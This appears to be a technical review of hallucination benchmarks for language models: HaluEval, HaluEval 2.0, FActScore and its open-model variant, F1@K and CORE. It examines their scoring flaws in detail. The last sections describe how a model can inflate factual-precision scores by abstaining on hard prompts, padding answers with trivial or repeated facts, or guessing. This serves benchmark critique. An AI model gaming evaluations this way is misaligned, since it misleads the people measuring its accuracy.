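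Alpaca's scores need a different explanation. If all its replies had been clear verdicts, a score of 6.68% would mean that it could tell true answers from false ones very well but consistently reported the opposite, since reversing its verdicts would make 93.32% of them right. It is much more likely that Alpaca often failed to reply with a clear "Yes" or "No" and that these replies counted as errors. If its clear replies were right half the time, a score of 6.68% would mean that only about 13% of its replies were clear. Li and colleagues don't explain how they counted unclear replies. They suggest that models do badly because the false answers closely resemble the true ones, which could explain a score near 50% but not one far below it.

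These results are therefore weak evidence about whether small open models could recognise falsehoods in 2023. Vicuna's 60.34% on question answering suggests some ability, since a model that always gave the same verdict would score lower. Most of the other open-model scores could reflect a tendency to give one verdict or trouble with the format.

### Evidence, reasoning and comparison

Li and colleagues also tried three ways of helping ChatGPT.

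| Prompt | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | Labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested | 90.73 |
| With reasoning steps | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 | 86.50 |
| With the correct answer for contrast | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 | not tested |

(ChatGPT's unaided score on the labelled replies is 86.22% here but 79.44% in the main comparison. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, which decides whether ChatGPT beats the program that approves everything.)

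Giving ChatGPT facts helped most on question answering, where accuracy rose by 14 points. Asking it to write out its reasoning lowered accuracy on question answering by 3 points and raised it on summaries by almost 3. Perhaps reasoning helps a model compare two texts in its prompt but can't supply a fact it lacks. Showing the correct answer next to the false one reduced accuracy to roughly chance on two of the tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to how similar the two answers are.

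HaluEval also reports that more than half of ChatGPT's failures in each task came from a single type of hallucination. For summaries, that type was information that is factual but goes beyond the document. However, the paper lists 3,106 failures of that type and elsewhere counts only 2,614 such summaries in the benchmark, so the breakdown can't be right as printed.

### Answer length gives many false answers away

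False answers in HaluEval's question-answering set are much longer than correct ones, averaging 66 characters against 14, according to *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023). Ninety per cent of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Without checking any facts, a rule that calls every answer of 25 characters or more a hallucination would therefore be right about 92.5% of the time on a balanced set, compared with 76.83% for ChatGPT when it is given the relevant facts. Friel and Sanyal work for Galileo, a company that sells hallucination detection, and rejected HaluEval when they assembled their own benchmark.

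The gap probably comes from the instructions for writing the false answers. Correct answers in this dataset are often just a name or a number, and the prompt let ChatGPT make its false answer about five words longer. The first examples in the testing prompt follow the same pattern, with "U.S. Highway 60" labelled as correct and a full sentence comparing the lengths of two canals labelled as a hallucination.

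ChatGPT evidently did not use this cue, or it would have scored higher. The risk is greater for detectors trained on HaluEval, because they can learn the cue from thousands of examples. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier on HaluEval and then removed the supporting text at test time. They measured its F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, so the classifier had been using the text there, but it fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering, where the classifier hardly needed the text.

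Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers that the classifier can spot from the question alone. Answer length would explain the result equally well, but they did not test for it. When they tested the same classifier on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, its AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance, and it labelled nearly every claim a hallucination.

They also trained a small Qwen model to prefer HaluEval's correct answers to its false ones. The model's hallucination rate, as measured by their classifier, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. They acknowledge that the model and the classifier learned from the same answer pairs. If both had learned to favour short answers, the measured rate would fall even if the answers became no more accurate.

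Length also somewhat predicts naturally occurring errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote to three sets of factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and the length of a single answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The best of the more elaborate detectors reached 0.78 and 0.73. Refusals counted as errors, which may have strengthened the link, since a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. Even so, length is a much weaker cue here than in HaluEval's question-answering set.

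Other paired datasets have the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses 15,443 pairs of answers about company filings, in which hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this with answers from four open-weight models on two datasets. A classifier that uses only length then has an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530, where 0.5 is chance level.

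Researchers can also avoid the problem by using HaluEval's questions without its recognition task. Deng and colleagues give a model the passage and question, hide the prepared false answer, and let the model answer the question itself. This tests whether the model's own answer is faithful to the passage, rather than whether it can recognise a false one.

### Scores for newer open models

Newer HaluEval scores are hard to compare with those from 2023 because researchers have changed the test. For example, the original dialogue prompt contained only the conversation and the reply, but the prompt in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds the supporting facts. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a version of the question-answering task that supplies the source text and has 10,000 items, 5,010 of them hallucinated. They trained a detector from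 Qwen3-4B and report that it outperforms earlier specialised detectors on HaluEval and does about as well as advanced general-purpose models. Their training data came from a separate set of Wikipedia articles, so the detector had less chance to learn HaluEval's length gap than a classifier trained on the benchmark.

Many evaluations still report plain accuracy. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing model safety, defines its HaluEval score as the percentage of prompts a model classifies correctly. This score has the same weakness as the 2023 scores when true and false answers are not equally common.

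*Halluverse-M^3* (2026), another recognition benchmark, includes results for larger open models. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V2.5, both from 2024, reached accuracies in the mid-to-high 70s on question answering in English and Arabic. All the open models did worse on summaries of dialogues, and accuracy was lowest in Hindi. Recognition seems to have improved since 2023, but these models are at least about ten times the size of the earlier ones and were tested on a different benchmark.

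### HaluEval 2.0: measuring what models write

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by most of the original HaluEval team, introduced HaluEval 2.0, which tests whether models produce false statements themselves. Its 8,770 questions cover biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. A model answers each question in its own words, then GPT-4 splits the response into factual statements and labels each one true, false or unknown. Only false statements count as hallucinations. On responses to 1,000 of the questions, GPT-4's labels matched human labels 91.5–94.7% of the time, depending on the subject.

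GPT-4 judges answers without looking anything up. If a model invents a book and GPT-4 answers "unknown", the invention does not count as a hallucination, even though Li and colleagues list unverifiable claims as a type of hallucination.

They report two rates. For n responses,

MiHR = (1/n) × Σ (false statements in response i / all statements in response i)

MaHR = (responses with at least one false statement) / n

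If one response contains ten statements, two of them false, and another contains two, both true, then MiHR is (0.2 + 0)/2, or 10%, and MaHR is 1/2, or 50%. A long response is more likely to include an error, so MaHR tends to be higher for models that write more.

| Model | Science: MaHR | Science: MiHR | General knowledge: MaHR | General knowledge: MiHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.27% | 4.19% | 47.19% | 13.21% |
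| Vicuna 13B | 34.44% | 8.75% | 65.43% | 29.15% |
| Vicuna 7B | 40.14% | 10.42% | 66.77% | 29.18% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 39.11% | 10.37% | 79.19% | 30.44% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 43.58% | 11.07% | 80.99% | 32.64% |
| Alpaca 7B | 40.74% | 12.74% | 65.65% | 29.57% |

The open models made false statements more often than ChatGPT in every subject. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat had a MaHR 1 to 6 points lower than the 7-billion versions in every subject. This advantage is not very stable, since the larger Llama 2-Chat did slightly worse than the smaller one in biomedicine and finance on the 1,000-question subset.

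Li and colleagues see an "implicit correlation" between recognising hallucinations and avoiding them, and give Alpaca as an example of a model that does badly at both. Their figures don't support this well. Alpaca had by far the worst recognition scores in 2023, but its responses contained false statements less often than Llama 2-Chat 7B's in four of the five subjects. However, its MiHR was higher in four subjects, probably because its responses were shorter. Alpaca's low recognition scores may also be mostly due to its failure to answer "Yes" or "No".

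Li and colleagues also tested possible causes of hallucination. They evaluated 11 versions of the open-weight model Baichuan 2 7B, saved after training on between about 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens. Scores on general benchmarks improved with more training, but the hallucination rate went up and down. They also asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce people, places and other subjects of Wikipedia articles. Both models hallucinated least about the subjects that Wikipedia mentions most often, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts.

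Few-shot prompting shows why it helps to have both rates. When the prompt included worked examples written by ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat 7B's MaHR on general knowledge fell from 77% to 54%, while its MiHR fell only from 33% to 30%. In biomedicine, MaHR fell by 9 points and MiHR rose slightly. MaHR may have improved more than MiHR because the model wrote shorter responses.

People who run open models on their own computers often use quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Li and colleagues conclude that quantization "largely elicits" hallucinations, but their results are mixed. Reducing Llama 2-Chat 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 raised its MaHR on biomedical questions from 69% to 77% but lowered it on general-knowledge questions from 77% to 74%.

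Li and colleagues warn that all of these rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because they again kept questions to which ChatGPT gave dissimilar answers. The effect is visible within the benchmark, where ChatGPT's MaHR in biomedicine is 15% on the full set but 49% on the subset, which they also chose using the similarity scores.

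## FActScore: counting the supported facts in a long answer

FActScore checks each fact in a long answer against a named source. HaluEval 2.0, which came slightly later, also splits a response into statements, but GPT-4 judges them from memory. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure and tested it on biographies, which consist mostly of specific claims that a reader can look up.

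### Why count facts instead of sentences

A sentence is too coarse a unit for scoring because it can be partly right. ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information per sentence on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Some earlier researchers labelled such sentences "partial support", which leaves a lot to the annotator's judgement. Others required every piece of information to have support, so a text that is two-thirds right gets the same zero as one that is one-tenth right.

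FActScore uses the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. Let y be a response and C the knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. Then

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it answers. Abstentions drop out of the average. Each response counts equally, however long it is. If a model gets 9 of 10 facts right in one biography and 20 of 40 in another, its FActScore is (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%, although only 29 of its 50 facts, or 58%, have support.

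FActScore is close to the mirror image of HaluEval 2.0's MiHR, except that claims nobody can verify also lower the score.

### A short biography, from text to score

Suppose a model answers a request for a biography of the actress Bridget Moynahan with these two sentences: "Bridget Moynahan is an American actress, model and producer. Her first film was *Serendipity*, which came out in 2001." Wikipedia describes her as an American actress and former model whose first film was *Coyote Ugly*, in 2000. The text contains six atomic facts:

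| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Bridget Moynahan is American | Supported |
| She is an actress | Supported |
| She is a model | Supported |
| She is a producer | Not supported |
| Her first film was *Serendipity* | Not supported |
| *Serendipity* came out in 2001 | Irrelevant |

The score is 3/6, or 50%. The last fact is true, but it is relevant only if *Serendipity* was her first film. Min and colleagues told their annotators to mark such facts "irrelevant". Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones do.

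The third fact is debatable because Wikipedia calls her a *former* model. A sample screen in the annotators' instructions shows "model" accepted, but a stricter annotator could reject it, lowering the score to 2/6 (33%).

### The three assumptions

The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this combination meets these conditions fairly well, and some of their data show how well.

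Two annotators labelled the same text in 10% of cases. They agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a commercial service that combines a language model with web search. About 70% of their disagreements were over debatable facts. For example, annotators disagreed on whether Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer supports the claim that he is an inventor. The article has "(inventor)" in its title and says that he patented a metal detector, but it also says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one about forty years earlier.

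Equal weighting is harder to defend. One sentence in the data says that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television programmes, but Wikipedia supports only her appearance in *ASAP*. Four of the sentence's eight atomic facts are supported, and two of those four describe *ASAP* itself (that it is a television show, and what its initials stand for). The facts that the other two programmes are television shows count as irrelevant because Garcia's appearances in them are unsupported. The sentence therefore scores 50%, although only one of the three appearances is supported.

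The third assumption fails only occasionally. Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See, and such inconsistencies accounted for 5% of the disagreements.

A true fact may also count as unsupported because Wikipedia omits it. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had stated about little-known people and found support for three, including the title of a memoir. This suggests that Wikipedia's gaps have a modest effect on the score, though 30 facts are too few for a precise estimate.

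### What people found in 2023

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly from the 20 combinations of five levels of prominence and four regions of the world. They asked each of the three systems for a biography of each person. InstructGPT first split the responses into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the results. Other freelancers, who had fact-checking experience, then labelled each fact using English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography, because a typical one contained 26 to 41 facts.

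| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | Facts per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | **42.5** | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | **58.3** | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | **71.5** | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 40.8 |

The score leaves out abstentions, so ChatGPT's is 50.0/85.8, or 58.3%.

PerplexityAI scored 71.5, lower than the researchers expected from a system that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. Much of the shortfall came from irrelevant facts, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the request. When asked about John Estes, for example, it described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of its responses contained at least one such irrelevant sentence, compared with about 1% for ChatGPT and InstructGPT. Without the irrelevant facts, about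 85% of PerplexityAI's facts are supported, compared with 65% for ChatGPT and 49% for InstructGPT.

PerplexityAI also made ordinary factual errors. In a sample of 30 of its unsupported facts, 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. For example, it described a baseball league's pitcher of the week as the pitcher of the year. Three of the 30 were annotation mistakes. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones had a citation.

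#### Rare people and later facts

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the least prominent, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half, even though it uses web search.

A FActScore therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers ask about. Min and colleagues gave obscure people as much weight as famous ones, so someone who asks ChatGPT mostly about celebrities should see fewer errors than its score of 58.3 implies.

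All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to start with facts like nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to more. The labelling rule may also contribute, because it counts true details that depend on an earlier error as irrelevant. A benchmark of short questions would miss these later errors.

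### The automatic version, step by step

Human evaluation costs $4 per biography, so few developers could afford it for every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic estimator, which uses an evaluator model to judge another model's output.

1. **Splitting.** A program divides the response into sentences. InstructGPT then breaks each sentence into atomic facts, following worked examples in its prompt. One example turns "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" into four facts.
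2. **Retrieval.** For each fact, a search program picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page. Each passage has up to 256 tokens.
3. **True-or-false judgement.** The evaluator model receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?". If its token probabilities are available, the program compares those of "True" and "False". Otherwise it reads the answer from the generated text.
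4. **Masked-token check.** A different kind of language model, one that fills gaps by drawing on a body of reference text, looks at the fact with one token hidden at a time. The program averages the probabilities that this model gives to the hidden tokens and accepts the fact if the average is high enough (the threshold is 0.3).
5. **Combination.** One version of the estimator accepts a fact only if it passes both the true-or-false judgement and the masked-token check.

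The masked-token check helps when the evaluator model relies on a stereotype instead of the evidence. The Llama-based evaluator accepted the false statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian even when given retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The masked-token check rejected the statement because a passage described him as a Canadian architect.

Splitting an answer into facts can distort the score before any checking starts. A worked example in the prompt splits the statement that the astronaut Michael Collins joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963 into five overlapping facts, from "Collins became an astronaut" up to the full statement. If only the date were wrong, four of the five facts could still count as supported. The same example turns "back-up Command Module Pilot" into a separate fact that he served as "the Command Module Pilot", which the original sentence does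 not claim. In the human study, people correcting InstructGPT's splits merged facts in 34% of cases and divided them in 18%.

The automatic version also has less evidence than the annotators, who could search all of Wikipedia, while it uses five passages from a single page. In a sample of 30 wrong judgements by the ChatGPT evaluator, 70% involved passages with no direct evidence for or against the fact. For instance, a checker may need to read an actor's whole page to notice that a film is missing and reject the claim that the actor appeared in it.

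Min and colleagues also tried turning each fact into a question and comparing the evaluator's answer with the expected one. This did worse than asking "True or False?" in seven of eight comparisons, because the questions were often vague. When asked for Samuel Oboh's job, the evaluator answered "Vice President", which was correct but did not match the expected answer, "Architect". The method therefore rejected a true fact.

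### What "less than 2% error" means

Min and colleagues report that their estimator has an error rate below 2%. This is the difference, in percentage points, between the estimated FActScore and the one from human labels, not the share of facts that the estimator misjudges.

The next table shows each system's estimated score, with the error in brackets. "Llama" is the open-weight Llama 7B tuned to follow instructions.

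| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama, no retrieval | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| Masked-token check alone | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| Llama with retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Llama with retrieval and masked-token check | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no retrieval | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
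| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval and masked-token check | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |

No single estimator has an error below 2 points for all three systems. The Llama-based combination is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Llama with retrieval alone works best for PerplexityAI, but its estimates are 14 to 17 points too high for the other two. The claimed error of less than 2% therefore holds only if we choose the estimator to suit each system.

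This pattern arises because a fact must pass both checks, so the combined score can't be higher than either check's score. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, each check alone accepts too many facts, and requiring both lowers the estimate to about the right level. For PerplexityAI, each check alone gives a score close to the human one, so requiring both makes the estimate too low.

Someone evaluating a new model without human labels can't know which case applies. Min and colleagues also picked the best estimator for each system using the same labels they used to measure the estimator's error, which tends to make the error look smaller than it would on new data. They recommend running both the Llama-based combination and ChatGPT with retrieval. Both rank the three systems correctly, although the combination reduces the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI from 13 points to 3.

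The rows without retrieval include a form of self-checking, in which ChatGPT judged facts from its own biographies without a source. It accepted 90.1% of them, while the human annotators accepted 58.3%.

### How errors on single facts cancel out

An estimator can misjudge many facts and still get the average score right if its errors cancel out. Suppose a biography has ten facts, six of them supported. An estimator that accepts one unsupported fact and rejects one supported fact still reports 60%. An estimator whose only mistake is accepting one unsupported fact reports 70%, so its score is less accurate even though it judged more facts correctly.

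More generally, let a be the share of all facts that an estimator wrongly accepts and r the share that it wrongly rejects. Then

estimated score − true score = a − r

while the share of wrong judgements is a + r. The error in the score can be zero even when a and r are both large. A program that tossed a coin for each fact would give every system a score of about 50. It would miss InstructGPT's true score by 7.5 points, about half the error of Llama with retrieval.

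Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well the estimators find individual unsupported facts, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. ChatGPT with retrieval scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. The Llama-based combination scored 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. ChatGPT with retrieval was better at finding unsupported facts for all three systems, even though its estimated scores were further from the human ones for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support, so they didn't cancel out in the estimated score.

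These figures allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes cancel. On ChatGPT's biographies, the annotators and the Llama-based combination both rejected about 41% to 42% of the facts. With an F1 of 70.5, only about 29% of all facts can be ones that both rejected. The combination must then have wrongly accepted about 12% of the facts and wrongly rejected another 12%. Nearly a quarter of its judgements would be wrong, although its estimated score was off by only 0.4 points. (The calculation is approximate because the F1 test used facts that people had corrected.)

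FActScore is therefore much better suited to comparing models over hundreds of biographies than to deciding whether a particular sentence is true. *VeriFastScore* (2025) shows a similar pattern. It replaces the several steps of VeriScore, a related measure, with one trained model, whose scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 for whole systems but only 0.80 for single examples.

There is little evidence of how well the estimator works outside biographies. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on natural language processing and checked the summaries against an archive of papers in that field. The estimator gave a score of 73.6, which was 7.4 points higher than the 66.2 from human labels.

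### The 2023 ranking

Min and colleagues then used the two recommended estimators to compare 12 models on biographies of 500 other people. Including a set of human-written biographies, there were 6,500 texts, which would have cost $26,000 to label by hand. The scores below come from PyPI's *FActScore* page, which documents the researchers' software.

| Model | ChatGPT with retrieval | Llama-based combination | Facts per response | Responded |
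|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 88.2% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 37.0 | 84.2% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 17.1 | 100.0% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 27.7 | 99.8% |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 16.6 | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6 | 40.7 | 50.9 | 76.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7 | 36.5 | 17.4 | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 91.0% |
| MPT-Chat 7B | 30.1 | 27.9 | 37.3 | 88.8% |
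| Oasst-Pythia 12B | 25.1 | 20.8 | 39.7 | 100.0% |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 24.6 | 100.0% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 38.0 | 66.6% |

All these models date from late 2022 or the first half of 2023, so the ranking is now of historical interest. Alpaca and Vicuna, both based on Llama, were the strongest open-weight models. Every model scored well below the human-written biographies.

Larger models did better than smaller ones in both the Alpaca and Vicuna families, the opposite of the early trend on TruthfulQA. Writing a biography depends mainly on how many facts a model has learned, not on whether it repeats myths. Size did not explain all the differences between families. Alpaca 7B scored more than twice as high as StableLM 7B, and higher than the two 12-billion-parameter models. Min and colleagues suggest the base model, the data and the training method as possible causes, but didn't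 test them separately.

The two estimators' scores have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a straight line. Even so, they differ by 13 points for GPT-4 and by only 1 for StableLM. One estimator scores GPT-4 above ChatGPT, and the other scores it below. Vicuna and Alpaca have similar scores at each model size, but Vicuna wrote about three times as many facts per biography, a difference that precision does not measure.

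Two of the software's default settings can also change a score. One lowers the score of a response with fewer than ten facts, a penalty the formula above does not include. The other leaves abstention detection off, so a user who wants to exclude replies such as "I don't know" has to turn it on or identify those replies separately.

### OpenFActScore: replacing the commercial models

Both recommended estimators depend on a commercial model. Even the Llama-based one needs InstructGPT to split the text, and the original Llama weights are now hard to obtain. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) adapted the software so that models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, can do both the splitting and the judging.

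One study tested Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo on Min and colleagues' human-labelled biographies. It measured how well each model split the biographies into atomic facts by comparing the model's facts with the ones that people had corrected, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Gemma averaged 0.867, Olmo 0.864, Llama 0.813 and Qwen 0.619. Qwen scored low at least partly because it wrote out its reasoning along with the facts.

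This is a limited test of splitting. Lage and Ostermann matched each generated fact to the closest human-corrected one, so a model could leave out half of a sentence's facts and still score well if the rest matched closely. InstructGPT also generated the facts that humans then corrected, which may favour models that split text in a similar way.

For judging, they compared each model's estimated FActScore with the human score. The brackets show how far each estimate is above or below it.

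| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 (+6.3) | 60.0 (+1.7) | 67.3 (−4.2) | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 (+2.8) | 56.7 (−1.6) | 62.5 (−9.0) | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 (+0.3) | 49.7 (−8.6) | 52.6 (−18.9) | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 (+24.6) | 78.4 (+20.1) | 82.4 (+10.9) | 55.6 |

(The paper's discussion mixes up some of the overestimates and underestimates. The signs here follow from the scores.)

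Gemma came closest to the human scores overall. The two original estimators' errors total 11.7 points for the Llama-based combination and 12.7 for ChatGPT with retrieval, so Gemma was about as accurate as either. Lage and Ostermann did not report how well the models judge individual facts, so some of Gemma's errors may also have cancelled out.

All four models ranked the three systems correctly, including Olmo, which overestimated InstructGPT's score by almost 25 points. This is not a demanding test, because the systems' scores are so far apart.

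Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma as the judge and Olmo for splitting. Olmo had scored slightly below Gemma on splitting, but its developers publish its training data as well as its weights, which makes it open-source in the strict sense. They ran this pair on the published biographies from ten of the models in the 2023 ranking. The scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from both original estimators, and they ranked the models in the same order as ChatGPT with retrieval.

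This correlation measures agreement with the earlier automatic scores, not with human judgments. A high correlation is also easy to achieve when models range from very weak to fairly strong, and it is weak evidence that the two methods agree on models with similar scores. For example, Alpaca 13B leads Vicuna 7B by 8.8 points when scored by ChatGPT with retrieval, but by only 1.0 point when scored by OpenFActScore.

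The scores themselves are much lower. GPT-4 gets 50.1 instead of 73.1, ChatGPT 46.5 instead of 71.6, and StableLM 9.2 instead of 17.3. Across the ten models, OpenFActScore's scores are on average about 15 points below those from ChatGPT with retrieval and 8 points below those from the Llama-based combination.

Gemma's judging doesn't obviously explain the gap, since it scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT slightly too high on the human-labelled data. Olmo's splitting may be one cause, for example if it produces more facts that the retrieved passages don't support. Lage and Ostermann did not test Olmo and Gemma together against human labels, so it is unclear which set of scores is closer to the truth.

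Researchers still use the same basic design. *FactSearch* (2026), for instance, splits a model's output into atomic claims, looks for evidence with an open-source search engine that users can run themselves, and judges each claim. Changing the splitter, source or judge can change the score, so FActScores are comparable only if all three are the same. A model that gets 50 from OpenFActScore may well be more accurate than one that gets 55 from ChatGPT with retrieval, as with GPT-4 and Alpaca 65B.

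## What a high factual precision score can hide

A model can raise its FActScore without becoming more accurate, for example by answering fewer prompts or by adding obviously true facts. The score can also be wrong because the evaluator split the text badly or the source is incomplete. Researchers have proposed fixes for most of these problems, some of which create new problems.

### Abstention and short answers

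FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average, so a model scores higher if it answers only the easy prompts. If ChatGPT had written only about the most prominent people covered in the 2023 human study, its score would have risen from 58.3% to about 80% with no change to the model.

The score also doesn't measure how much a model writes. Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B had almost the same score in the 2023 ranking, but a typical Alpaca biography contained roughly 8 supported facts and 9 unsupported ones, while a typical Vicuna biography contained roughly 24 supported facts and 27 unsupported ones.

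A short answer can also leave out something essential. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that ends with her being declared illegitimate. Its factual precision is high, but it omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

The 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models* proposed a measure called F1@K, which also takes account of quantity. The same paper introduced SAFE, an evaluator that checks facts with Google Search. For a response with S supported facts and N unsupported ones,

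precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported facts that earns full recall. If S is zero, so is the score.

Suppose a model supports 7 of its 10 facts, then deletes two false facts and one true one. Its precision rises from 0.70 to 6/7, or 0.86. At K = 10, however, its recall falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so F1@K barely moves. Other values of K give different verdicts on the same edit:

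| Response | Precision | F1 at K = 5 | F1 at K = 10 | F1 at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 supported, 3 unsupported | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 6 supported, 1 unsupported | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The shorter response wins when K is below 11 and loses when K is above 11.

F1@K also brings back an incentive to guess. When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(S + N + K). Below K, adding a fact raises the expected score if the chance that the fact is supported exceeds half the current score. A model that scores 0.70 with fewer than K supported facts can therefore raise its expected score by adding a fact with only a 40% chance of being supported. An abstention scores zero, the same as an entirely false biography. Kalai and colleagues criticise ordinary benchmarks for the same reason.

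Researchers also define the measure differently. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set K to the median number of facts per response across all the tested models for each type of prompt, which ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for detailed factual questions. Adding wordier models to the comparison can therefore raise K and lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* facts, which gives a lower K. *VeriFastScore* prints a recall formula that counts unsupported facts as well as supported ones. If that is not a misprint, the edit above would lower the score at K = 10 from 0.82 to 0.77.

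### Trivial and repeated facts

F1@K only counts supported facts, so a model could reach K by padding its answer. FActScore has a similar weakness because it gives every fact equal weight. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write bad biographies. One version of each model wrote trivial statements, and another repeated easy facts in different words. The table compares their scores with those of the unmodified Mistral model. The last column shows the scores after applying Core, the researchers' proposed filter.

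| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher with trivial statements than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't help GPT-2 in the same way, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person to repeat.

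Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was applied.

Core works between the splitting and checking steps:

1. A language model, or the user, lists statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes".
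2. A second model estimates how probable each claim in the response is, given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an obvious claim weighs almost nothing and a surprising one weighs more.
3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set may imply another. It also limits how many claims can lack support in the sentence they came from.
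4. The usual evaluator checks only the claims in that set.

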